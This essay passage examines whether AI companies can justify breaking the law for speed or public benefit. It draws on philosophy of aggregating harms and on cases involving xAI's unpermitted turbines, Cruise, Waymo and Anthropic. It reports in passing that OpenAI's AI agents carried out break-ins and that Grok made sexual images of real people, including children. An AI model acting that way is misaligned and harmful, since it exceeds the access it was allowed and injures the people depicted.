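| it doesn't spread dangerous abilities | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong, if safeguards are lost |

The second principle probably serves the companies best. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a newsletter article, argues that the technique itself can't make distillation unlawful, and that the legal dispute is about how the rival obtained the answers. A company can therefore train on books it bought and still object to fake accounts. But it can't defend pirating books, because it would have obtained those dishonestly too. Anthropic's complaint is consistent with its position on bought books, and would be inconsistent only if Anthropic also claimed it had been entitled to the pirated ones.

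A company that relies on its own terms of service has to respect other people's too. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, defines a distillation attack partly by the intent to extract a model's capabilities in violation of the provider's terms. If a newspaper's website forbids AI training, a developer that collects its articles anyway is doing something similar, though it may be able to argue that it never agreed to the terms. Anthropic has been sued over collecting content from Reddit.

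The last principle is the only one under which distillation is wrong but using pirated books is not. It is a serious reason to stop a rival from copying a dangerous model. But it would apply equally if the rival had Anthropic's permission and paid for every answer, so it can't support a complaint about theft or free-riding.

The first principle matters most for the argument from speed. Anyone who excuses illegal copying because AI benefits the public would have to excuse DeepSeek too, if its cheaper models also benefit the public. OpenAI isn't asking for this excuse, since it says its training is lawful. A company that sees a penalty as a price, and thinks it may take books and pay later, should also be willing to let a rival take its model's answers and pay later. Anthropic wants the copying of model answers to stop, and has asked for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and governments.

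The law on distillation is unsettled as well. Karim (2026) explains in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that AI companies have to rely mainly on contracts to prevent it. Copyright gives them little protection because a chatbot's answers may not qualify for it. RIIPL, an institute at Rutgers University, asks whether distillation is theft of trade secrets or lawful reverse engineering, like taking apart a machine you bought to see how it works. AI companies thus favour a stricter reading of the law when others copy from them than when they do the copying. Litigants normally do this, but a company that wants others to accept uncertain rules in its favour must also accept some that go against it.

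The US government has a similar problem. On September 1, the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) supported OpenAI on fair use. A week later, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Klaassen objects in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (2026) that the government can't consistently take both positions. This objection is weaker if the government is complaining about fraudulent access, since fair use doesn't cover fraud. But it is a fair criticism of any official who thinks the difference is that one group of companies is American. Hughes would call that a demand for partiality, which he doesn't accept as a reasonable defence of a law.

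Even if an American company is hypocritical, its rivals are not entitled to take what they like. Chinese AI companies also rely on contracts and property, so Hughes's first argument applies to them, although they have much less influence over American law. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance, which created TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result.

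## The view that benefits to many do not excuse harm to a few

Hughes objects to lawbreaking because it is unfair to people who follow the rules. Another objection, which would apply even if there were no rules, is that some losses are too serious to impose on one person for the sake of small gains to others, however many others gain. This is an objection to aggregation, which means adding up different people's gains and losses to decide what is right. Philosophers have argued about aggregation for decades, mostly using invented stories about rescues.

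### One man's pain and millions of viewers

The best-known story comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998; quoted in Bertram, *Philosophers and the World Cup*, 2006). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match with an hour left, and freeing him requires switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks we should free him now, however many people are watching.

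Someone who adds up gains and losses can't promise that. If an hour of shocks is a million times as bad as missing 15 minutes of football, then Jones has to wait when more than a million people are watching.

Scanlon meant his theory, contractualism, to avoid this result. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and each person may object only on her own behalf. Because the viewers cannot combine their objections, Jones's objection to an hour of agony is stronger than any viewer's objection to missing part of a match. Bertram doubts that most people share Scanlon's intuition.

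### Taurek's coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) had already taken a more extreme position. He imagines six people who need a drug to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to decide between David and the five, and he would do the same if it were fifty people against one.

Taurek asks us to imagine that David owns a drug that could save either him or five other people. Taurek thinks David does nothing wrong by keeping it. If we tell David that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" None of the five would lose more than he would. Taurek thinks suffering doesn't add up across people, because however many people have minor headaches, none of them has a migraine.

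Taurek infers that if David may save himself, a third party may save him too. Parfit (1978) examines this step in *Innumerate Ethics*, using a choice between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. He asks whether we might have a duty to save the life even if the owner of the arm doesn't. An obvious reason to think so is that the owner would sacrifice his own arm, while we would sacrifice nothing.

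In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says he was wrong to rule out aggregation altogether. Suppose the tide is rising and a rescuer can reach either one swimmer or a pair. The lone swimmer's reason to want rescue balances the same reason held by one member of the pair. Nothing balances the other member's reason, so the rescuer must save the pair.

Scanlon still thinks we should free Jones, because the viewers' enjoyment isn't relevant to that decision. It would be relevant to scheduling routine maintenance, which the station should do when few people are watching. Relevance therefore depends on the decision and on what people owe each other, as well as on the size of the loss. Scanlon admits he has no general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few larger ones.

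### Norcross on headaches and speed limits

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends adding up harms across people, even if this means that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He thinks one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than a larger number of some lesser injury, and so on down through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If every step is correct, one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to find a step that fails or deny that "less bad than" carries over from one step to the next.

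Norcross also argues that most of us already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save American lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the country is obliged to impose one. Morris (2011) reports an estimate that repealing the federal limit of 55 miles per hour led to 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005.

One might reply that a government that allows faster driving doesn't kill anyone or intend anyone's death. Norcross answers with the story of Fred, who is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of hour-long headaches in the next town and passes a drowning baby as he rushes to catch a train. If he hurries on, he won't have killed the baby or intended its death, but most people would still condemn him.

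A more promising difference between the cases seems to be that the baby will certainly die without Fred's help, whereas a higher speed limit gives each driver a faster journey at slightly greater risk.

### Adding up only comparable harms

Many philosophers want a position between Taurek's and Norcross's. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the common judgements that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but that we should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Mann (2026) defends a similar view, on which weaker claims can be added together against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

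*On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's rule in steps. Each person we could help has a claim on us, and her claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would be without our help. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. We then add up the relevant claims on each side and help the side with the larger total.

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from being bedridden 40, and a claim to be spared a headache 0.001. Suppose also that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. Three people's claims to be saved from being bedridden then outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death, by 120 to 100, but claims to be spared a headache are too weak to count against it, even if there are a billion of them.

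Philosophers disagree about why the small claims do not count. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) lists several explanations, including that considering someone else's lost finger would disrespect a dying person, and that it is wrong to prefer saving one's own finger to saving another person's life.

The rule can also give strange results. Suppose we can help either a million people with claims of 1 each or 50,000 people with claims of 10 each. All the claims are relevant, so the rule favors the million by 1,000,000 to 500,000. If we then add two dying people, with claims of 100 each, to the million and one to the 50,000, the claims of 1 become too small to count against a claim of 100, but the claims of 10 still count. The rule now favors the 50,000 by 500,100 to 200, even though we added more to the other side. Joe Horton calls a problem of this kind part of a "fatal dilemma"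 for the middle view. Hart, who wrote the 2024 paper, argues that it is neither fatal nor a dilemma.

### Complaints before and after the event

Whether a person can reasonably object to a risk may depend on whether we judge it before or after the harm occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. Cars were probably in Bob's interest before the accident, but afterwards he has a much graver complaint than anyone who would have had to walk without cars.

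Suppose a new technology gives each of 100 million people a benefit worth $50 and a one-in-a-million risk of death, which each of them would pay $10 to avoid. Beforehand, everyone is $40 better off, but we should expect about 100 people to die. Then suppose everyone still gets the $50, but the whole risk falls on 10,000 people who live near the company's plant, each of whom has a 1 in 100 chance of dying. Valued at the same rate, this risk costs each of them $100,000.

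| | Everyone shares the risk | 10,000 neighbours bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Total benefit | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Total cost of the risk | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Beforehand, each person at risk | gains $40 | loses $99,950 |
| Afterwards, each person who dies | has lost her life and gained $50 | has lost her life and gained $50 |

Someone who only adds up costs and benefits will accept both projects, while someone who judges each person's prospects beforehand will accept only the one with shared risk. Someone who compares individual complaints afterwards will reject both, and seems committed to rejecting cars too. Scanlon once judged complaints afterwards, but according to the encyclopedia he and most other contractualists now judge them at least partly beforehand.

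The situation in the second column is common. *At Risk with No Benefit* (Waisman, 2026) points out that environmental risks of death tend to fall on people who don't benefit from the activity that causes them.

The choice of timing also affects a later argument. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) claims that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. If those risks are better than five million day-long headaches, then one death is better than the headaches. Someone who judges beforehand can reject the first step, because a person who is certain to die has a stronger objection than anyone facing a tiny risk. Those who judge afterwards can reject the second step, because about five people will die to spare the others a headache.

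Neither way of judging works well in every case. Suppose a city lets ambulances speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people accept that policy but would reject one that forbade a driver to brake for a pedestrian in front of him if the delay would kill five patients. The ratio of lives is the same, but the second driver can see who will die. A company whose turbines slightly increase the risk of asthma across a city is like the speeding ambulance, but once doctors have identified children whom the exhaust is making ill, the company is more like the driver who can see the pedestrian.

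Judging an act only by each person's risk beforehand can also let someone ignore a harm that is sure to happen. In one example, a hundred workers are in a field with a hidden mine. Someone else can disarm it, but he will catch pneumonia if he does. If he doesn't, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker's risk is only a tenth as bad as catching pneumonia, so the other man's objection seems stronger than any worker's. Yet most people would think he should disarm the mine. A company could make the same mistake by spreading a harm over so many people that each one's risk looks trivial.

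### When paying for a risk is enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked why we don't let people violate each other's rights whenever they pay full compensation. Part of his answer was that full compensation only returns the victim to where she started, so the violator keeps the whole gain. If the company in the turbine example had needed its neighbours' agreement, they could have demanded part of the $2 million it kept after compensating them.

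Nozick also thought fear was a reason to prohibit some harms even when victims are compensated. If anyone could legally break your arm as long as they paid you for it, you would worry even if nobody ever did it, and nobody would compensate you for the worry. He was more willing to allow a violation with compensation if people don't fear it and getting consent in advance would be very expensive.

By these standards, paying people afterwards is easier to justify for copying their books than for exposing them to toxic fumes or dangerous AI agents, because few authors live in fear of being copied. A developer would still have to show that it couldn't have bought licences.

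Nozick added that if we forbid someone an ordinary activity because it is too risky, such as driving for a person with epilepsy, we may owe that person compensation. This offers little support to AI companies, since people don't need to train frontier models to live a normal life.

### Three patterns of harm from AI

Harm from AI companies can be distributed in at least three ways. Copying might cost millions of writers a few dollars each. Pollution from a data centre might make a few neighbours seriously ill. An experiment might carry a small chance of killing everyone. The table shows when each of four ways of judging would permit these harms.

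| | Small loss to very many | Grave loss to a few | Small chance of disaster for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add up everything** | If total gains are larger | If total gains are larger | If expected gains are larger |
| **Compare individuals afterwards** | If someone gains more than any one writer loses | Only to spare someone at least as grave a loss | Only to spare someone at least as grave a loss |
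| **Add up comparable claims** | If comparable gains are larger, or if it saves a life | Only to prevent enough comparable harm | Only to prevent enough comparable harm |
| **Judge each person's prospects beforehand** | If every writer can expect to gain overall | Not if the neighbours can expect to lose | If everyone can expect to gain |

Users of the chatbot Grok who turned photographs of real people into sexual images also caused grave losses to a few. Under three of the four approaches, the users' convenience or amusement would not excuse those losses. Under the fourth, which adds everything up, it would excuse them only if there were an enormous number of such users.

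Limits on aggregation don't always count against AI companies. If copying books saved a patient's life, she would be in Jones's position and the writers would be like the football viewers. If each writer lost a few dollars, their losses could not outweigh her life, however many writers there were. An illustrator who lost her livelihood would have a much stronger claim than those writers.

But the copying would still have to save a real patient. *Negligence* (1999) compares two speeding drivers. Amy is taking her child to hospital in what she reasonably believes is an emergency. Beatrice is driving to a business meeting, and reasonably believes that missing it would delay a health care system and might cost several lives. Counting the lives at stake may favour Beatrice, but only Amy has the excuse of an emergency. An AI executive who breaks the law to get a cure sooner is usually more like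 Beatrice.

Taurek's and Scanlon's stories also concern whom to help, while an AI company may be harming people or taking what belongs to them. Taurek would toss a coin to decide who gets a drug that he owns, but says that if the five attacked David and took David's drug, they would be murderers. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits because serious injuries prevent people from living normal lives and pursuing their own aims. Keating finds the same priority in American safety law, which often requires more precautions than cost-benefit analysis would.

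A chance of disaster for everyone is harder to judge, partly because no launch date in Bostrom's model is best for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another problem for contractualism. If humanity dies out, no future people will exist to object to the principle that allowed it. The people killed could object, but a theory that counts only their complaints may understate how bad extinction would be.

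### Whether a harmful technology counts as innovation

In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) say it is questionable at best to call AI systems innovative if they systematically violate people's fundamental rights. They defend the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, and argue that good regulation helps innovation.

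Part of their answer follows from their definition of innovation as "inherently synonymous with responsible innovation", which excludes any irresponsible system, however new or useful. But suppose a model trained on pirated books helped chemists discover an antibiotic. Refusing to call the model an innovation wouldn't make the antibiotic less effective or settle whether its benefits justified the piracy.

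Their historical evidence is more useful, though it mostly concerns safety. In 1959, an American or Canadian airline passenger had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The risk in the United States or the EU is now about 1 in 29 million. Eguiluz and colleagues credit increasingly strict regulation, but aircraft and navigation technology also improved, and they don't try to separate the effects. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, led the United States to require rigorous clinical trials. This is good evidence that weak rules can be disastrous, but it doesn't show that strict ones speed up research.

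When Eguiluz and colleagues reply to critics who say that regulation slows innovation, they point to harms such as fake political recordings and biased decisions. The critics could be right about the delay even if all those harms are real. A better argument in the paper is that we often can't foresee a technology's harms until it is too widespread to change easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. That counts against companies that want to release a system now and deal with the victims later.

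Rights are another way to limit aggregation, since they protect an individual even when violating them would benefit many others. But the paper also supports assessing whether an interference with rights is proportionate, which involves weighing the interference against its purpose. It doesn't explain how many people would have to benefit, or by how much, to justify the interference, so the assessment raises the dispute between Scanlon and Norcross again.

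### Roads, vaccines and who decides

A defender of AI companies can reply that if we had refused every trade of this kind, we would have no roads or vaccines. Road builders know that some people will die in crashes, and a vaccine that saves thousands may severely harm a few. Keating, the legal scholar who gives priority to avoiding harm, nonetheless accepts in *Pricelessness and Life* (2005) that we must trade lives against goods as ordinary as convenience.

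This reply defeats any view that forbids all risk of grave harm. Someone who judges a policy by each person's prospects before anyone is harmed can accept most roads and vaccines, because the people exposed to the risk usually share the benefit. But some people who never drive die from traffic pollution, so shared benefits can't fully explain why such risks are acceptable.

One can answer that governments made these trades under public rules, whereas a company that breaks the law makes the trade itself and keeps the profit. Norcross argues against one version of this answer, that the victims of fast driving chose the rules by voting. He points out that only about 39 per cent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, that speed limits weren't a campaign issue, and that children can't vote. He also denies that every victim benefits from faster driving or freely accepts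 the risk.

Norcross is right that we can't assume each victim consented, but public rules have other advantages. Legislators use the same roads as everyone else, usually gain little from any one driver's hurry, and can lower the limit if too many people die.

Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide whom to save with his own drug, accepts that a coastguard captain may have a duty to rescue the larger group. The captain's ship belongs to all the islanders, who could have agreed to this policy before they knew where they would be in an emergency. But if most of them live in the north, the southerners know in advance that the policy will favour the northerners, so they have much less reason to agree. Similarly, people who live next to a data centre may have a fair complaint even if it has every permit.

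If the company ignores the permit rules, its neighbours have a further complaint. Legislators who set a limit on turbine exhaust have already accepted some illness in return for electricity. A company that exceeds the limit imposes more illness on its neighbours than the legislators allowed, and makes money by doing so.

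## Does breaking the law save time?

Anyone who excuses a violation because AI will do so much good assumes that the violation makes that good arrive sooner. We can check that assumption with rough numbers in two cases. In the first, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, ran gas turbines for its data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, before it had air permits. The second involves two driverless-car companies. Cruise withheld facts about a crash from its regulators and has since closed, while Waymo went through the permit process and now gives more than half a million rides a week.

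### Two sites near Memphis

xAI's first data centre in the area, Colossus 1, began operating in South Memphis in June 2024. The company says it built the site in 122 days. According to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), it installed 35 gas turbines there without any permits. The law centre represents xAI's opponents, but county officials did not deny that turbines were running without permits. They said an exemption allowed this for up to 364 days, as Fortune (2025) reported. A lawyer for the centre, Patrick Anderson, answered that turbines had no such exemption and that more than 364 days had passed anyway.

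In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. xAI had applied in January, so the permit took about half a year.

xAI then did much the same on a larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) opens with "Move fast and break things" and quotes xAI's boast that its construction was "outpacing every estimate". The number of turbines kept rising after the suit began. The table combines the complaint with the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a count of 46 turbines in the Memphis Flyer, and court filings reported in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

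| When | Unpermitted turbines in Southaven | Nitrogen oxides they could emit per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 18 | no estimate |
| December 2025 | 27 | about 1,730 tons |
| April 2026 | 33 | about 2,510 tons |
| Later in spring 2026 | 46 | over 4,000 tons |
| June 2026 | 57 | no estimate |

Nitrogen oxides are a main cause of smog. The estimates come from xAI's opponents and assume that every turbine runs all year, so actual emissions were probably lower. The NAACP says that even 27 turbines made the plant by far the largest industrial source of these gases around Memphis, ahead of a plant that emitted 743 tons. The NAACP is comparing the xAI plant's potential emissions with the other plant's actual emissions, but the gap is wide enough that the ranking may well be right.

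Mississippi later gave xAI a permit for a different set of 41 turbines in Southaven. According to the NAACP's brief, these would emit about 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a quarter of what the first 27 turbines could emit. So if xAI had obeyed the law, the neighbours would still have had a power plant nearby, but it would have polluted much less.

The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Tens of thousands of people live, work or study nearby. About 39 per cent of Southaven's residents are Black, as are more than half in neighbouring Horn Lake. The air was already bad, and the American Lung Association gives the counties on both sides of the state line an F for ozone. One nurse who lived less than a mile away slept in earplugs because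 of the noise and has since moved. The court papers mostly describe raised risks and worried neighbours, so we can't say how many people the turbines have made ill.

### Seven months of electricity

The dates in the court papers allow a rough estimate of the time xAI gained. Its subsidiary applied for the Southaven permit on August 22, 2025, revised the application in January, and got the permit on March 11, 2026, 201 days after applying. The Clean Air Act requires a company to have the permit before it starts building.

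xAI's first turbines arrived on August 1, 2025. Thermal images show at least nine running on October 31, so it took no more than 91 days to get from delivery to electricity. If xAI had waited for the permit and then worked at the same pace, it would have had power around June 10, 2026. By going ahead, it gained about 222 days, or a little over seven months.

The seven-month estimate may be too low, because a permitted plant needs pollution controls that take time to install. It may also be too high, because xAI could have applied sooner. Its subsidiary bought the land in July 2025, and a company that knew it would need hundreds of megawatts could have chosen the site and started the paperwork months earlier. Part of the seven months is time that xAI lost by planning late and then made up by exposing the neighbours to more pollution.

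Seven months of electricity also doesn't necessarily advance AI by seven months. The first 18 turbines were all powering the data centre by November 2025, so xAI evidently had chips to run. But in late 2026 the most capable public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The turbines probably helped xAI keep up with its rivals, but it's hard to name anything the public can do with AI today that it couldn't yet do without them.

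The time was valuable to xAI itself. Mississippi's governor puts xAI's investment in the state at about $20 billion. At a 10 per cent annual return, each idle day would cost about $5.5 million. The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Even if a court counted 27 turbines as 27 violations, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day. A company that considered only money would not have waited, unless it expected a judge to order the turbines shut off.

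### Are the turbines "mobile"?

xAI says that it broke no law. On July 25, 2025 it told Mississippi's environmental regulator about its plans, and four days later the regulator replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines needed no permit. Each would sit on a trailer, which made it "mobile", and stay for less than 12 months, which made it "temporary". xAI did at least ask somebody before it started building in Southaven, and it says it relied on the answer.

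The NAACP replies that a state regulator can't waive a federal requirement. Mississippi's rules do exempt mobile sources, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines these as motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. Federal standards treat gas turbines above a certain size as stationary even if they sit on a trailer. One of the models in Southaven is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. xAI has put its turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas and water lines. The NAACP also says that there is no exemption for temporary turbines, and that Mississippi's rules provide permits for plants that stay only briefly at a site.

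The claim that the turbines were temporary has become less credible. Our Tupelo reported that on July 30, 2026, the state agreed to let 13 of them run past the original 12-month deadline, three of them for up to five months longer.

Judge Debra Brown has so far sided with the NAACP. On October 30 she refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the view did not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizens' groups cannot constitutionally enforce the Clean Air Act. She has not yet decided whether xAI is liable or what it would have to pay.

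In June the US government asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, with a declaration from a Pentagon official, Cameron Stanley. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*, Stanley wrote that xAI's model had helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war on Iran, and that the military would fall behind if the data centre lost power. The EPA joined the request in July (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*), although six months earlier it had written that it historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary. On October 19 the judge let the government take part in the case but not end it. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government does have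 the power to end the case.

Stanley's declaration is the most official version of the argument from speed. But it is a reason for the government to make an exception, and xAI had been running turbines for months before anyone at the Pentagon made that argument to the court.

The alleged violation has saved xAI time so far, and a court could not take back the seven months even if the NAACP wins.

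### Cruise and Waymo

On August 10, 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed both Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, had started charging for driverless rides there the year before and was ahead of Waymo in the city.

On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early accounts to regulators left out the dragging. Its staff played a video of the crash to some officials but didn't mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found in January 2024 that the staff had meant for officials to learn of the dragging by watching the video, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some of them from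 seeing it properly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the safety of the cars and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide two days later, and within two months its chief executive had resigned and it had dismissed about a quarter of its staff. It later paid $112,500 to the state commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

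The penalties add up to about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02 per cent of what General Motors had invested. Cruise could have paid that and carried on if it had faced no other consequences for hiding the dragging. Losing its permits and the trust of the officials who issued them did far more damage.

Concealment was not the only cause of Cruise's failure. General Motors said it closed the business because of the time and money needed to expand and because of growing competition. Regulators had already made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet in August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. If Cruise had been honest, it might still have been suspended, but it would have negotiated to get its permits back without a reputation for hiding safety problems.

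Waymo has broken rules as well. San Francisco gave its cars 589 parking tickets in 2024, according to The Washington Post. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month, it had issued two more safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets.

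### What a year's delay costs in injuries

Waymo has an unusually good case that delay hurts people. It says its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

Waymo produced this figure itself. Under its published method, it takes human crash rates from police reports in the areas where it operates, raises them to allow for injuries that nobody reports to the police, and weights them towards the places where its cars drive most. For its own cars, it counts every crash that causes an injury, whoever was at fault. Companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check at least the count of Waymo's crashes. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would compare better with Waymo than the average driver does. The record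 is also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles would normally involve only about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on the same streets, which is close to the benchmark in Waymo's earlier comparisons, and that a driverless fleet covers 200 million miles a year. If each of those miles replaces one driven by a human, the fleet prevents

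200 × 4 × 0.82 ≈ 660

injury crashes a year. But robotaxis drive some miles empty, and some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home. If a third of the miles replace no human driving, the fleet prevents about 530 human crashes and has about 140 of its own, for a net gain of about 390.

That is the gain from one fleet at its present size, but an early delay also holds back all later growth. Suppose driverless cars would do 1 per cent of American driving in their first year, then 2, 5 and 10 per cent, and stay at 10. If they start a year late, their share in those same years is 0, 1, 2 and 5 per cent, and it reaches 10 the year after. The shortfalls of 1, 1, 3 and 5 percentage points add up to 10, so the one-year delay eventually loses a full year of the benefit at its final size. About 2.4 million people are injured on American roads each year. If driverless cars cut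 injuries by 82 per cent on a tenth of all driving, the delay would mean nearly 200,000 more people injured.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made an earlier version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* in 2017, before there was a driverless service to measure. In their model, allowing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers usually saves more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. In some scenarios, it saves hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

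### How much of the delay did the law cause?

These calculations show how much harm a delay does, whatever its cause. To use them as an argument against the permit process, we need to know how long Waymo would have taken without it.

Arizona required very little of driverless-car companies, yet the technology still took about 11 years to reach the public there. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and the company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. San Francisco got a full paid service almost three years after Phoenix, but its streets are harder to drive. Waymo only began carrying its own employees there without a human driver in March 2022, about 16 months before the commission's decision. Sixteen months is therefore a fairly generous upper limit on the delay caused by California's rules, since Waymo was still improving its cars and expanding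 its fleet during that time. The most obvious purely bureaucratic delay was the six weeks by which the commission postponed its final vote.

If each delay pushed back all of Waymo's later growth by the same amount, then at the fleet's present size, the six-week delay led to about 75 more injury crashes and the 16-month delay to about 875. Regulators should consider the people hurt in those crashes when they postpone a vote. But most of the wait for driverless cars was due to engineering, and breaking the law would not have shortened that part.

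A company that skips the process also risks ending up like Cruise. Suppose Waymo could have gained 16 months by selling rides without permission, but would have lost five years if the state had shut it down in response. Selling rides without permission would have saved time on average only if the chance of a shutdown was below 27 per cent (16 ÷ 60). If the gain had been only six weeks, the chance would have needed to be below about 2 per cent.

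The public loses less from a shutdown than the company does. After Cruise stopped, San Franciscans could still ride with Waymo. The public also gains less than the company does when the company gets ahead. If Cruise had pulled ahead of Waymo by breaking the rules, riders would have had driverless cars sooner, but only by the length of that lead.

Officials' trust seems to explain much of the difference between Cruise and xAI. Cruise misled the officials who could withdraw its permits, and they withdrew them. Mississippi's regulator had told xAI to go ahead, and later gave it a permit and an extension, although hundreds of residents had attended a hearing in February, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. The people who distrust xAI are its neighbours, who have to go to court to stop it. Uber survived years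 of defying officials because its riders took its side. Breaking the law tends to delay a company when it offends someone who can stop the business quickly.

### Which results apply to frontier AI

The turbines are already a frontier AI case, and we can expect similar results wherever a data centre has its chips and is waiting only for a permit. Copyright is different, because pirating books may save a developer time even if it could get them lawfully. Anthropic, for example, later got books lawfully by buying printed copies.

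Delaying a general-purpose model could also do harm in principle, but nobody can do Waymo's calculation for one. A driverless car does one job that people already do, and police have counted the crashes for decades. A chatbot writes code, advises patients and helps criminals, and we have no rate of injuries per million conversations to compare it with. A developer could make this comparison for a single use, such as spotting tumours on scans, and would then have a much stronger case for hurrying that use than for hurrying AI in general.

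Cruise's experience applies only partly to AI companies. California could take its cars off the road in a day because they needed a permit to operate. An American developer needs no such permit to release a chatbot, so a loss of trust affects it more slowly, through customers, lawsuits and new legislation. It can still lose time by choosing to pause its own work, as OpenAI did with some training after its agents' break-ins. The comparison with Cruise would be much closer if governments began to license frontier models, because a developer that hid a dangerous test result would be hiding it from regulators who could shut it down.

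The harm from a driverless car accident is also limited. A bad crash kills a few people, and the company can stop the fleet while it looks for the fault. So it is reasonable to allow the cars on the road once they are safer than the average driver, and to learn from the crashes that remain. A good average safety record is much weaker evidence for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Even 270 million miles of driving were too few to compare deaths precisely, and a model that causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses could have a clean record until then.

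## Can the people harmed be paid afterwards?

A company that breaks the law has a better excuse if it can later make up for the harm. That depends on whether anyone can find the victims, whether they can reach a court, whether a court can value their loss, whether the damage can be undone, and whether the company can afford to pay. The answers are very different for Anthropic, which copied millions of pirated books and has begun to pay for some of them, and for xAI, whose chatbot Grok turned photographs of real people, some of them children, into sexual images.

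### Seven million pirated copies

In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what Anthropic did. No trial had tested the evidence, and he accepted the plaintiffs' account of the piracy for the purposes of his ruling.

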